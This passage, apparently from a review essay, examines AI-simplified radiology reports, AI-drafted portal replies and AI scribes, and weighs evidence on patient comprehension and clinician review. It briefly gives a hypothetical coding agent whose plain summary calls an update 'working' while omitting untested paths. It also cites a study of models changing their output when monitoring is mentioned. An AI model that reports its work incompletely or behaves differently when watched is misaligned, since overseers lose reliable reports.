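Clinicians' ratings also suggest that an accurate rewrite is not always ready to give to a patient. On five-point scales, clinicians gave the rewrites an average of 4.45 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness, but 3.93 for suitability for release and 3.79 for absence of potential harm. The last two averages come from a handful of small studies. Alabed and colleagues think these lower scores reflect worries about errors, oversimplification and patients reading bad news without context.

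The models in these studies are old. Of the 38 studies, 35 used OpenAI's GPT models, mostly GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Clinicians rated GPT-4 more accurate than GPT-3.5 (4.77 against 4.09), and today's models probably make fewer outright mistakes than either. MGRI Blog's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* describes a study from May 2026 in which two neuroradiologists found few clinically relevant errors. But newer models may not have improved equally at everything. A model with more medical knowledge can also give more convincing reasons for a headache. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review, compared how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed a requested reading level and concluded that newer models are not automatically better at it.

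The error rate of AI rewrites should also be compared with how often patients misunderstand the original. In Stephan and colleagues' study, people who read an original MRI report answered 46% of the questions about it wrongly. A rewrite with a serious error in one case out of a hundred could still leave patients much better informed on average. The objection is that errors in a rewrite have different consequences, because a clear but false sentence doesn't prompt the patient to ask someone, as an unknown term does.

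### Feeling that one understands

Most studies of simplified reports measure perceived understanding, which is how well readers think they have understood. In ten of the studies in the meta-analysis, 268 patients and other lay people rated both an original report and its rewrite. The rewrites scored 2.00 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.46), even though they were often longer than the originals. They were longer because models add definitions and analogies as well as replacing difficult words.

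Horr and colleagues found nearly the same difference without showing anyone both versions. They recruited 100 people from a radiology waiting area in Kiel, Germany, and gave half of them the original brain scan report and the other half the rewrite. Nobody knew that an AI had been involved. On average, readers rated the rewrite 4.00 out of 5 for clarity and structure, against 2.17 for the original, and 4.03 for tone and trust, against 2.83.

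These readers rated the text that contained the three unsupported statements. They had no way of noticing that the statements were unsupported, since they had not seen the original and most had no medical training. Horr and colleagues warn that people may trust a text because it is easy to read. A high clarity rating therefore cannot show that a reader has learned the right things from a rewrite.

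Preference has the same limitation. In the Milan study, 314 people compared original breast imaging reports with the 50-word summaries, without knowing which was which, and preferred the summary in 63.3% of 2,965 comparisons. The share was similar for normal findings (64.8%) and those most suggestive of cancer (62.4%), so people seem to want plain language for bad news too. But more than a third of the comparisons favoured the original report, and the researchers did not test whether anyone understood either version.

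Accounts of this research can blur the distinction between comprehension and self-reported comprehension. *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a survey about AI summaries of lung screening scans and states that the summaries "increased comprehension and reduced anxiety", but the title of the underlying paper refers to "self-reported comprehension". The survey participants were online volunteers. *AI summaries clarify lung screening results* lists urgency, next steps, risk and prognosis as the main needs the summaries left unresolved.

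### Testing what readers understood

Stephan and colleagues tested the understanding of 576 people without medical training, recruited at a hospital in Mainz, Germany. Each person read one document, either the original or ChatGPT's rewrite, and then answered multiple-choice questions that were the same for both versions. Readers of the originals got 62.2% right, and readers of the rewrites got 82.2% right.

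The gain from the plain version varied with the document. Correct answers rose from 53.7% to 80.3% for the MRI report and from 61.8% to 88.7% for the discharge summary. For the pathology report, they rose only from 51.3% to 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Because a computer assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that a simplified version can improve understanding. It is weaker evidence about what a hospital would achieve day to day. The study used only one document of each type. The researchers generated ten rewrites of each and chose one they had confirmed was complete, whereas a portal would normally show the model's first attempt. Independent experts did not check the meaning of every rewrite, so additions like those in Kiel could have gone unnoticed. Nearly a quarter of the participants also left before finishing the questions.

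A larger trial found a much smaller benefit. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) recruited 803 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Half read an original brain MRI report, and half read a version by ChatGPT 5.2, which the researchers had asked to explain the report "in simple terms". On a quiz scored out of 7, readers of the simplified version averaged 5.78 and readers of the original 5.61, a statistically significant (p = 0.007) but tiny difference.

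| Study | Readers | Measure | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horr and colleagues | 100 people in a radiology waiting area | Rating of clarity and structure, 1 to 5 | 2.17 | 4.00 |
| Stephan and colleagues | 439 people who finished the questions | Correct answers | 62% | 82% |
| Alarifi and colleagues | 803 paid online readers | Correct answers | 80% | 83% |

The online readers had little room to improve, but that can't fully explain their small gain. They already got 80% right with the original, and about 92% of them reported having a degree, so they may have found the report easier than most patients would. But the simplified version eliminated only about an eighth of their wrong answers, while the simplified versions in Mainz eliminated more than half.

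Inattention may account for some of the rest. The readers earned 25 cents each and had no personal interest in the scan. Despite their degrees, only 27% reached the "adequate" level on a standard test of reading health information, which suggests that many had misreported their education or were not reading carefully. People who skim score about the same with either version, which shrinks any real difference in the results. A patient reading about her own brain would presumably pay more attention, so the trial probably understates the benefit for patients, though nobody can say by how much. The report may also have been easy to follow, or people may have been able to guess the quiz answers without reading it closely.

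Some studies do involve patients in ordinary care. AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports* describes an early pilot trial by Kayla Berigan and others in Vermont. Patients who received their reports, with or without an AI summary, understood more than those under standard care, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing the report at all. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) included 800 patients and found that three models made reports more readable, but this does not show that patients understood them correctly.

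None of the 38 studies in the meta-analysis evaluated simplified reports in real-world use. The newest models in the studies described here, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are about a year old. So there is still no good test of what patients understand when a current model explains their own results, or of whether they then keep the right appointments.

### Simplified versions and anxiety

Doctors often assume that jargon frightens patients and plain language calms them. Sun and colleagues' results seem to support this. They measured the anxiety of 100 heart patients with a short questionnaire scored from 6 to 24. The average score was 8.4 after the scan, 20.1 after patients received the standard report, and 12.8 after they read the simplified version.

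However, the study had no control group. Every patient read the standard report first, so anxiety might have fallen because the shock wore off or because patients expected the second text to help. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the fall as an upper bound on the benefit.

The scores are also strangely regular. The published averages and spreads match what we would see if 62 patients went from exactly 8 to exactly 19 and the other 38 went from exactly 9 to exactly 22. A hundred people are unlikely to react so uniformly to different news about their hearts. Until another team repeats the study with a control group, this study is weak evidence about anxiety.

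The online trial did have a control group, and it found no difference in anxiety, which averaged 3.24 out of 5 with the simplified version and 3.23 with the original. This fits the earlier distinction between distress at the news and distress at not understanding it. But people reading about a stranger's scan have less to fear, so the trial could easily have missed an effect that patients would feel.

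Across the whole sample, people who scored higher on the quiz reported slightly more anxiety (a correlation of 0.18, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Alarifi and colleagues call this the "paradox of clarity" and draw a bolder conclusion from it, suggesting that obscure terms may protect some patients from alarm.

The correlation doesn't show that understanding causes anxiety, because the study randomized which version people read but not how well they understood it. People who understood more also differed in many other ways, some of which could affect anxiety directly. Health literacy, for example, had a stronger correlation with anxiety (0.28) than quiz scores did. Conscientious readers may both answer more questions correctly and take the imaginary diagnosis more seriously. Anxiety could also improve understanding, if worried people read the report more carefully.

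The randomised comparison avoids these problems, but it cannot settle the question either, because simplification raised quiz scores by only 0.17 points. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, a gain that small would raise anxiety by about 0.02 points on the five-point scale, far too little for a trial of 803 people to detect. A fair test would need patients who are reading about themselves and a simplified version that improves understanding as much as the Mainz versions did.

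Even if understanding their reports made some patients more anxious, that would not be enough reason for hospitals to keep reports obscure. A patient who correctly learns that her tumour may be growing has reason to worry and to call her oncologist.

### When the two versions disagree

With two versions, a patient and her doctor may discuss her case from different texts. Suppose the patient in the Kiel example were real and had read in the simplified version that her meningioma was causing her headaches. Her neurologist, having read only the original, would tell her that the tumour was probably unrelated to them. She might conclude that he had missed something or was playing it down, and he would not know where she got the claim. He could avoid this by reading the simplified version before each appointment, but that would give him a second text to read.

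Showing the versions side by side is only a partial safeguard. The patient needs the simplified version because she can't follow the original, so she will struggle to notice where they differ. She will probably believe the one she understands. Horr and colleagues recommend that the original remain the authoritative document. This gives doctors a clear rule, but it also means that when the versions conflict, the one the patient can't follow overrides what the hospital gave her to read.

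AI can also write several different plain versions of the same report. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports*, Bozer and Pekçevik (2025) gave 100 reports to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot and asked, "Can you explain my radiology report?" Two radiologists jointly scored the answers on scales from 0 to 2.

| Feature of the explanation | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
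|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 0.88 | 1.18 | 1.62 |
| Guidance for the patient | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Suggested diagnoses or treatments | 1.09 | 1.50 | 1.69 |

The identical scores for correctness suggest that a three-point scale was too coarse to distinguish the chatbots. The other rows show how much correct explanations can vary. A patient who asked Copilot about a scan would typically read more about doubts and possible treatments than one who asked ChatGPT about the same scan. If her portal also offers a simplified version, she has to reconcile that with the rest. The chatbots have changed since the researchers collected the answers in May 2025, but different models will presumably still add different things.

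A hospital can prevent some disagreements between versions by storing one lay version of each report. If the portal generates new text each time the patient opens the report, she may notice slightly different wording and wonder what has changed. If the hospital stores the text, it must replace it whenever the radiologist corrects the original, or the patient will keep reading the mistake.

Disagreements between versions can also cause harm outside medicine. The coding agent from the earlier example could write a technical summary for the engineer and a plain one for her manager. If the technical summary lists the code paths the agent tested and the plain one just describes the update as working, the manager may approve a release the engineer would have held back. Neither will notice the difference unless one of them reads both summaries.

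One way to make differences visible is to tie the plain text to the original. Alabed and colleagues mention research projects and commercial products that keep the radiologist's report on the screen and add links to explanations. A portal could similarly link every sentence of a simplified version to its source sentence. The claim about the headache would then have nothing to link to, and software or a reviewer could flag it before release. Links are less useful against false certainty. "Your tumour has started to grow again" would link to "suspicious for tumor progression", and someone would still have to notice that the original is less certain.

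## Whether expert review protects the lay reader

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to notice when an AI rewrite has turned a suspicion into a fact. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, the researchers doubt that reviewers catch every critical error before a letter goes out, especially under the pressure of a normal working day. Some people argue that an AI system can write as it would for an expert because an expert will check the text before anyone else reads it, but the researchers point out that this argument depends on reviewers catching every such error.

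AI-drafted replies to portal messages are a good test of the argument, because researchers can compare what the AI wrote with what clinicians sent.

### From the draft to the patient

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes how physicians use AI drafts to answer patients at UC San Diego Health, one of the first health systems to build drafting into its record software. When a patient writes about a refill, a result, paperwork or a general question, a language model drafts a reply, usually within a minute. The physician sees the draft next to the message and chooses whether to start from it or from a blank page. The patient receives only the final version, so she cannot tell what the physician changed.

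Suppose a patient with a dry cough asks about her chest X-ray and whether she can fly next week. The draft reply says the X-ray was "unremarkable" and tells her to keep taking 20 mg of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but she takes 10 mg. Lisinopril can cause a dry cough, yet the draft includes no question about when the cough began and doesn't mention the flight.

| Problem in the draft | Physician who reviews it | Patient who reads it |
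|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Can find it by checking the chart | Can find it on the packet, but may think the doctor has raised the dose |
| No answer about the flight | Can find it by rereading her message | Notices at once |
| No question about when the cough began | May think of it, though nothing in the draft is a reminder | Probably doesn't know that it matters |
| "Unremarkable" | Understands it and reads on | May misunderstand it without realising |

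With enough time and attention, the physician could catch the first three problems, but may still miss "unremarkable" because medical training makes the word look harmless. One in five people at the Minnesota State Fair misunderstood it. A second physician with the same training would be little help. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes, in discussing diagnosis, that another reader makes care safer only if that reader doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Similarly, the engineer who checks the coding agent's summary may not see how her manager could misread it.

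### What the drafts leave out

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians at Dartmouth Health, and used most of them to train models. For the tests, they compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to 700 messages. Clinicians had sent 300 of these replies as part of their regular work, and paid clinicians wrote the other 400 using a guide to what a good reply contains.

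| Content of the reply | Clinicians | AI without adaptation | AI trained on the guide's themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |

Without adaptation, the models gave explanations and recommendations where a clinician would often have asked a question first. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The model's draft reply suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer looking only for false statements might have approved that draft.

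The table's figures come from three small models, with about eight billion parameters each, and the clinicians wrote some of their replies under better conditions than usual. The gap between a leading model and a hurried doctor may be narrower than the table shows.

The hospital did not allow the models to answer real patients, so Seegmiller and colleagues could only estimate how much editing the drafts would need. On the 100 messages they could show to commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the best drafts when given a short description of the themes. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinician had written, but only 20% of the drafts' own content matched the clinician's reply. The researchers combined these shares into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% saving in edits. Deleting a sentence is easier than writing one, so the score is only a rough guide to effort, and it does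 not directly measure time.

When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, slightly worse than Gemini's. Much of the estimated editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, and a heavily edited draft was not necessarily bad.

Newer models probably need less correction than the drafting tools many hospitals started with. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing the source. Drafts from the record vendor Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians expected to edit the drafts from the hospital's systems much less.

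### Errors that physicians send on

Fewer edits are a good sign only if the reviewer would have noticed a mistake. Joshua Biro and others tested this in 2025 by giving 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one physician dealt with all four. Epocrates adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

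In this simulation, the physicians did not know the patients, and a careless reply would hurt nobody. A doctor who had changed a patient's dose last week might well notice the old dose in a draft. The reported results also don't include replies physicians wrote unaided, so they cannot show whether patients would have been better off without the drafts.

A smaller study suggests that AI drafts reviewed by a doctor can be safer than answers a busy doctor writes from scratch, even if the doctor misses many of the errors in the drafts. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts of others, and revised the remaining drafts by telling the AI what to change. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, judged 14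 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with 7 of the edited drafts and 5 of those revised by instruction.

Clinicians also protect patients by ignoring poor drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automatic checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they didn't.

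This protection could weaken as drafts improve, because people check less when a system has usually been right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. After that, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. This effect on experts is worrying, even though 12 of the 40 later suggestions were wrong, a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept.

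### Changing facts more often than wording

The eye surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly, and their edits show what experts look for. A surgeon corrected a draft that said no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery. Another draft told patients to fast for six hours, which suits a general anaesthetic, but most cataract patients have a local one and need to fast for only two.

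Across both editing conditions, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections, but only 9 changes that reworded or restructured an answer for clarity. Many deletions probably helped patients too, since the surgeons cut repetition and vague advice to consult a doctor. But one edit replaced ECCE, the abbreviation for a type of cataract operation, with SICS, the abbreviation for a type more common in India. This made the answer more accurate locally, but a patient may not know either abbreviation.

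Surgeons also approved some advice that they would have given differently. In one draft, the AI told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The surgeon who reviewed it would have said two weeks but left it because it was "not completely wrong". A patient who had heard "two weeks" in the clinic would then have conflicting instructions from the same doctor and no way to know that the AI wrote one of them.

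No patients took part in the study, so nobody knows which answers they would have misread. Other studies also left patients out. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, for example, 49 clinicians judged AI replies more readable than doctors' replies. Clinicians are poorly placed to judge how readable a reply is for patients, since they already know what the words mean.

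### Reading time and length

Reviewing AI drafts takes time that the drafts were supposed to save. Tai-Seale and colleagues compared 52 physicians who volunteered to use the drafts with 70 colleagues who did not, across 10,679 replies. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), and their replies were 17.9% longer. The time spent writing did not change significantly. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a more favourable result from New York University, where drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. However, the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that clinicians never answered, so reviewing unused drafts may cancel out the saving.

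The physicians in San Diego typically spent about half a minute reading and another minute on the reply. The eye surgeons were faster, averaging 27.9 seconds per draft. They averaged 50.2 seconds on the drafts they edited, which implies about 21 seconds on each one they approved unchanged. That is enough time to read a short answer once, but hardly enough to check a chart or consider how someone else might understand the answer. Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer from scratch (52.0 seconds), so a surgeon in a hurry had a reason to approve the draft unchanged.

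Clinicians with more time can review AI drafts better. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians spent an average of 5.1 minutes reviewing each AI-drafted leaflet about jaw disorders, compared with 18.5 minutes rewriting one themselves. The reviewed leaflets were as accurate as the clinicians' own and kept the AI's shorter sentences. A hospital can spare five minutes for a leaflet that thousands of patients will read, but not for every reply about a prescription refill.

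Longer replies have both benefits and drawbacks for patients. In San Diego, a 103-word draft about a sore elbow raised the possibility of an X-ray. The physician sent a 59-word reply that kept only the draft's first sentence and explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury. The shorter version gave the patient a clearer answer, but it required a physician willing to discard most of the draft.

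### Telling patients that AI helped

A patient who knows that AI wrote a message might read it more sceptically, or ask about something that looks odd. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) studied how disclosure affects satisfaction in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. They sent a patient panel at Duke University's health system imaginary exchanges about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan, and 1,455 people responded. They varied who had written the reply and, separately, who the patient was told had written it.

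People were more satisfied with the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and felt more cared for by 0.43 points. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But regardless of who wrote the reply, people were 0.13 points less satisfied when told it came from AI than when told it came from a human. The effect was about the same for the possible cancer as for the refill.

These differences are small, and at least three-quarters of people were satisfied in every condition. The replies came from GPT-3.5 in 2023, and patients' attitudes may have changed since then. Physicians had checked the replies for accuracy, and about 80% of the respondents whose education was known had a degree. The survey measured whether people liked a message, not whether they understood it, so the preference for AI is not evidence that review had made the replies safe to read.

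Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure even if it somewhat lowers satisfaction, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from. The wording of the disclosure affects how useful it is. When the researchers asked people to rank five statements, the most common first choice was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That statement is reassuring, but a patient cannot tell from it whether Dr. T. wrote the message or only glanced at it.

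San Diego's default statement told patients that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. If the doctor sends a draft unchanged, the statement is false and could make the patient trust the message more than she should. The software records whether the doctor changed anything, so it could easily avoid this error. It is harder to establish whether the doctor read the draft carefully.

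### Visit notes

AI-written visit notes go through a similar check, but the clinician reviews them mainly as a record for colleagues. Clinicians vary widely in how much they change. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that among 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly every document and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. These figures are self-reported, and *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a low editing rate can mean either that the drafts are accurate or that nobody is looking closely.

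Review is good at catching conspicuous mistakes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes made by speech recognition. Some AI scribe errors are just as easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the word for "plant care".

Missing information is harder to see, and it may be the most common problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in scribes' notes. They also ran acted and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 unedited notes. Human notes are not a reliable standard either. An AI audit found important discrepancies in all 98 of the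 clinician-written notes they checked, though no human confirmed that count.

Two of the scribes recorded a physical examination after a telephone call. A patient reading that note would know that nobody had examined her. She would be less likely to notice that it had left out a warning sign she mentioned in passing, because she may not know it was one.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with final notes from 200 visits in California. They included only notes that clinicians had edited, and sorted 713 edited passages by what had changed.

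| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Lay words to jargon, or the reverse | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Some of these edits make the note harder for the patient to read. One of Guo and colleagues' examples changes "pain" to "myalgia", which means muscle pain, and another changes "right arm" to "R arm". They describe turning patients' expressions into medical terms as one of five main patterns. A clinician writing for colleagues has good reasons to do this, but it means review can make a text harder for lay readers, even when the AI's draft was plain enough.

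Patients could in principle correct what clinicians miss, since many already report errors in their notes. But there is little evidence that they do so with AI-written notes. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* found that most patients who had experienced a scribe accepted it, but did not cover whether they thought it was accurate. One clinician quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* wrote that "patients don't read my notes". If that is common, patients will catch few errors.

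### No second check after signing

Immediate release makes the radiologist's review more important. Under the Mayo Clinic's old delay, the doctor who ordered a scan had time to read the report and ask the radiologist about anything strange. With immediate release, if an AI tool drafts the report and the radiologist misses an error, the patient may see it before any other doctor does.

The hospital can correct a report later, but a patient who has read the first version may not look again. The hospital also can't easily add a routine check between signature and release, because that would hold back a finished report and might count as interference under the information blocking rule. A check before the signature avoids this problem, but it has to be quick because the same clinician is already checking the facts.

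### What a draft could flag

Software could make better use of that time by pointing the reviewer to likely problems. Asking a second AI whether a note is good enough doesn't work well for omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether they scored the faulty note lower, which guessing would achieve half the time. Eight versions of the checker succeeded in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

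The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. On real scribes' notes, one such method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the notes in which earlier checks had found nothing. Some of the flags in the second group may have been correct. A clinician who gets too many false flags will probably start to ignore them.

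*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that lists ten likely omissions from a hospital summary. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of its suggestions. At least one considered 56.4% important, but they agreed on only 28.4%. In a trial with three clinicians, *CARE* (2026) found that flags for omissions and invented content did not noticeably slow review. These early results suggest that checking a short list of possible omissions is easier than looking for omissions without one.

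For portal replies, the list could include questions for the patient. The draft about the cough could come with a note to the physician that lisinopril may be the cause and that the patient hasn't said when the cough began. Seegmiller and colleagues similarly suggest that the software prompt clinicians about what to cover instead of writing it for them.

Reviewers seldom change wording unprompted, so the review process should flag it separately. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents, has physicians record ambiguous phrases, overcomplex terms and unsafe oversimplifications as errors, alongside wrong doses and missing appointments. This makes physicians check the wording, but one who doesn't see that "unremarkable" is ambiguous will not record it. The flags should therefore come from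 evidence about lay readers, such as the Minnesota survey. Software could underline phrases that patients are known to misread. The physician could then change "unremarkable" to "showed nothing to worry about" in a few seconds, if that is what the X-ray showed.

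## Telling an AI system who will read its text

Reviewers would have less to correct if the AI system wrote for the right readers from the start. A drafting tool might avoid "unremarkable" if it were told that the patient will read the report. An *audience specification* is information given to an AI system about who will read its text, what they know and what they will use it for. It can be a single sentence, and a hospital can write it once for thousands of reports.

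### The reader a model infers from the request

If nobody tells a model who will read its text, it has to guess from the request. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, about the company's rules for how its models should behave, explains that the assistant has only the current interaction to go on and "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". Downstream use includes showing the text to somebody else.

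The same rules let users change a model's tone and style just by how they write, but require an explicit instruction for the model to depart from truthfulness or objectivity. Suppose a radiologist types "new enhancing nodule, c/f progression", where "c/f" stands for "concerning for". A model that follows these rules has good reason to answer in equally technical prose, and the radiologist usually wants that. The abbreviations are a good clue to what the radiologist knows, but they give the model no information about the patient who will open the report.

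Fuentes and Mueller looked for this kind of inference inside three small open models. They compared the models' internal activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with that on sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They used the average difference to score how expert the user appears to the model. They then asked 2,000 questions from 20 occupations, adding a line in which the user claimed either the matching job or an unrelated one. For nearly every occupation, claiming the matching job raised the score.

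To find out whether the score affects the writing, they raised or lowered it while the model answered. The reading level of the answers rose and fell with the score. In one example, a developer asks what to include in a first pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. Llama 3 normally went straight to the advice. With the score lowered, it first explained what a pull request is, although the user had just said they were a developer.

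These models are from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters, and the artificial pushes may have been stronger than the effect of any job title. Still, the experiment supports a plausible account of how an expert's request leads to expert prose. It also shows a danger in letting the model guess. Users who called themselves low-income got simpler answers than those who called themselves high-income, though income doesn't show what people know about their own jobs. Stating the user's occupation generally narrowed such gaps.

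*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models wrote longer messages when the prompt mentioned an audience, and used more varied words when it mentioned monitoring. Neither change necessarily helps a patient, who may need fewer and more familiar words. A useful specification therefore has to describe the readers, not just mention them.

### How closely models follow a stated reader

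Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested how well models adjust their writing to different readers. They gave the models 98 scientific questions with expert-written answers and asked for five versions of each answer, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Each version was supposed to contain more jargon, facts and text than the one before. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words. They then repeated the test with a wider range of readers, from a child to an expert.

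The table shows how often jargon increased, as it should have, at the lowest and highest steps of each range.

| Model | College student to junior PhD student | Postdoc to senior researcher | Child to teenager | Graduate student to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 28% | 100% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 60% | 99% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 55% | 100% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra reasoning | 99% | 77% | 100% | 93% |
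| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99% | 60% | 98% | 64% |

The models reliably distinguished between the two least expert readers but often failed to distinguish between the two most expert. GPT-5.1 usually wrote with less jargon for the senior researcher than for the postdoc. This may not be a mistake, since a senior researcher has no obvious need for rarer words than a postdoc does.

Changing the labels made a large difference. For the best model, jargon rose at every step for 46% of questions with the academic readers and for 80% with the wider range. The result for the number of facts with the wider range was 51%. This is well above chance, since five versions in random order would come out in the right sequence less than 1% of the time, although Panigrahi and August call it close to chance.

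The test is fairly encouraging for hospitals, because a patient and an oncologist differ much more in expertise than a postdoc and a senior researcher. But a count of unfamiliar words, like a readability grade, does not measure understanding. The models also wrote all five versions in one go, so they could make each one differ from the last. A tool drafting a single report has no other version to compare it with.

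Panigrahi and August also watched 16 people, most of them researchers or students, use a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar topics. Seven described the level they wanted in follow-up messages. A patient reading a finished report can't send follow-up messages, so whoever requests the report has to describe the patient's level in advance.

Experts also differ in ways that a label such as "expert" doesn't specify. Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025), in *Research Borderlands*, interviewed ten researchers who rewrite their papers for other fields. Nine said they emphasize different aspects of the work for each field, while only four mentioned changing the jargon. Language models that tried the same kind of rewriting tended to make the papers' introductions more alike. An oncologist and a family doctor also use a scan report for different decisions, and the instruction "write for a doctor" doesn't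 specify which decisions the report should support.

Developers can instead train the model to write for particular audiences. *CWF* (2026) describes a system for popular science writing with a separately trained component for each audience. Unlike a written specification of the reader, this method requires example texts for every audience.

### Describing the situation

Translation is the broadest test of written specifications, because the same sentence often needs different words for different people. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) had models translate English sentences with and without a short note on the audience, tone and purpose. For example, one sentence came with a note that it was a sarcastic message between two female friends. An AI judge then scored each translation from 0 to 100 on how well it suited its purpose. The table gives average scores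 for translations into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese.

| Model | Sentence alone | With the surrounding paragraph | With a note on audience and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 63.9 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 74.2 | 71.8 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 82.6 | 80.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 87.2 | 88.1 | 97.4 |

The note raised the scores of the three larger models by about ten points. The judge's scores agreed well with a native speaker's for French, but only moderately for Khmer and Ukrainian.

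The surrounding paragraph lowered the Gemma 3 models' scores, even though it contained clues about the reader. When Merx and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model write its own note from the paragraph before translating, the paragraph raised the score by 6.5 points instead of lowering it by 2.3. Gemma 4's written reasoning suggests why, since it tended to start with a draft and then go over individual words without first addressing who would read them.

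A drafting tool with access to a patient's whole chart may have a similar problem. The chart might show that she reads every result in the portal, but the tool may make little use of that fact until a person or the tool itself turns it into an instruction.

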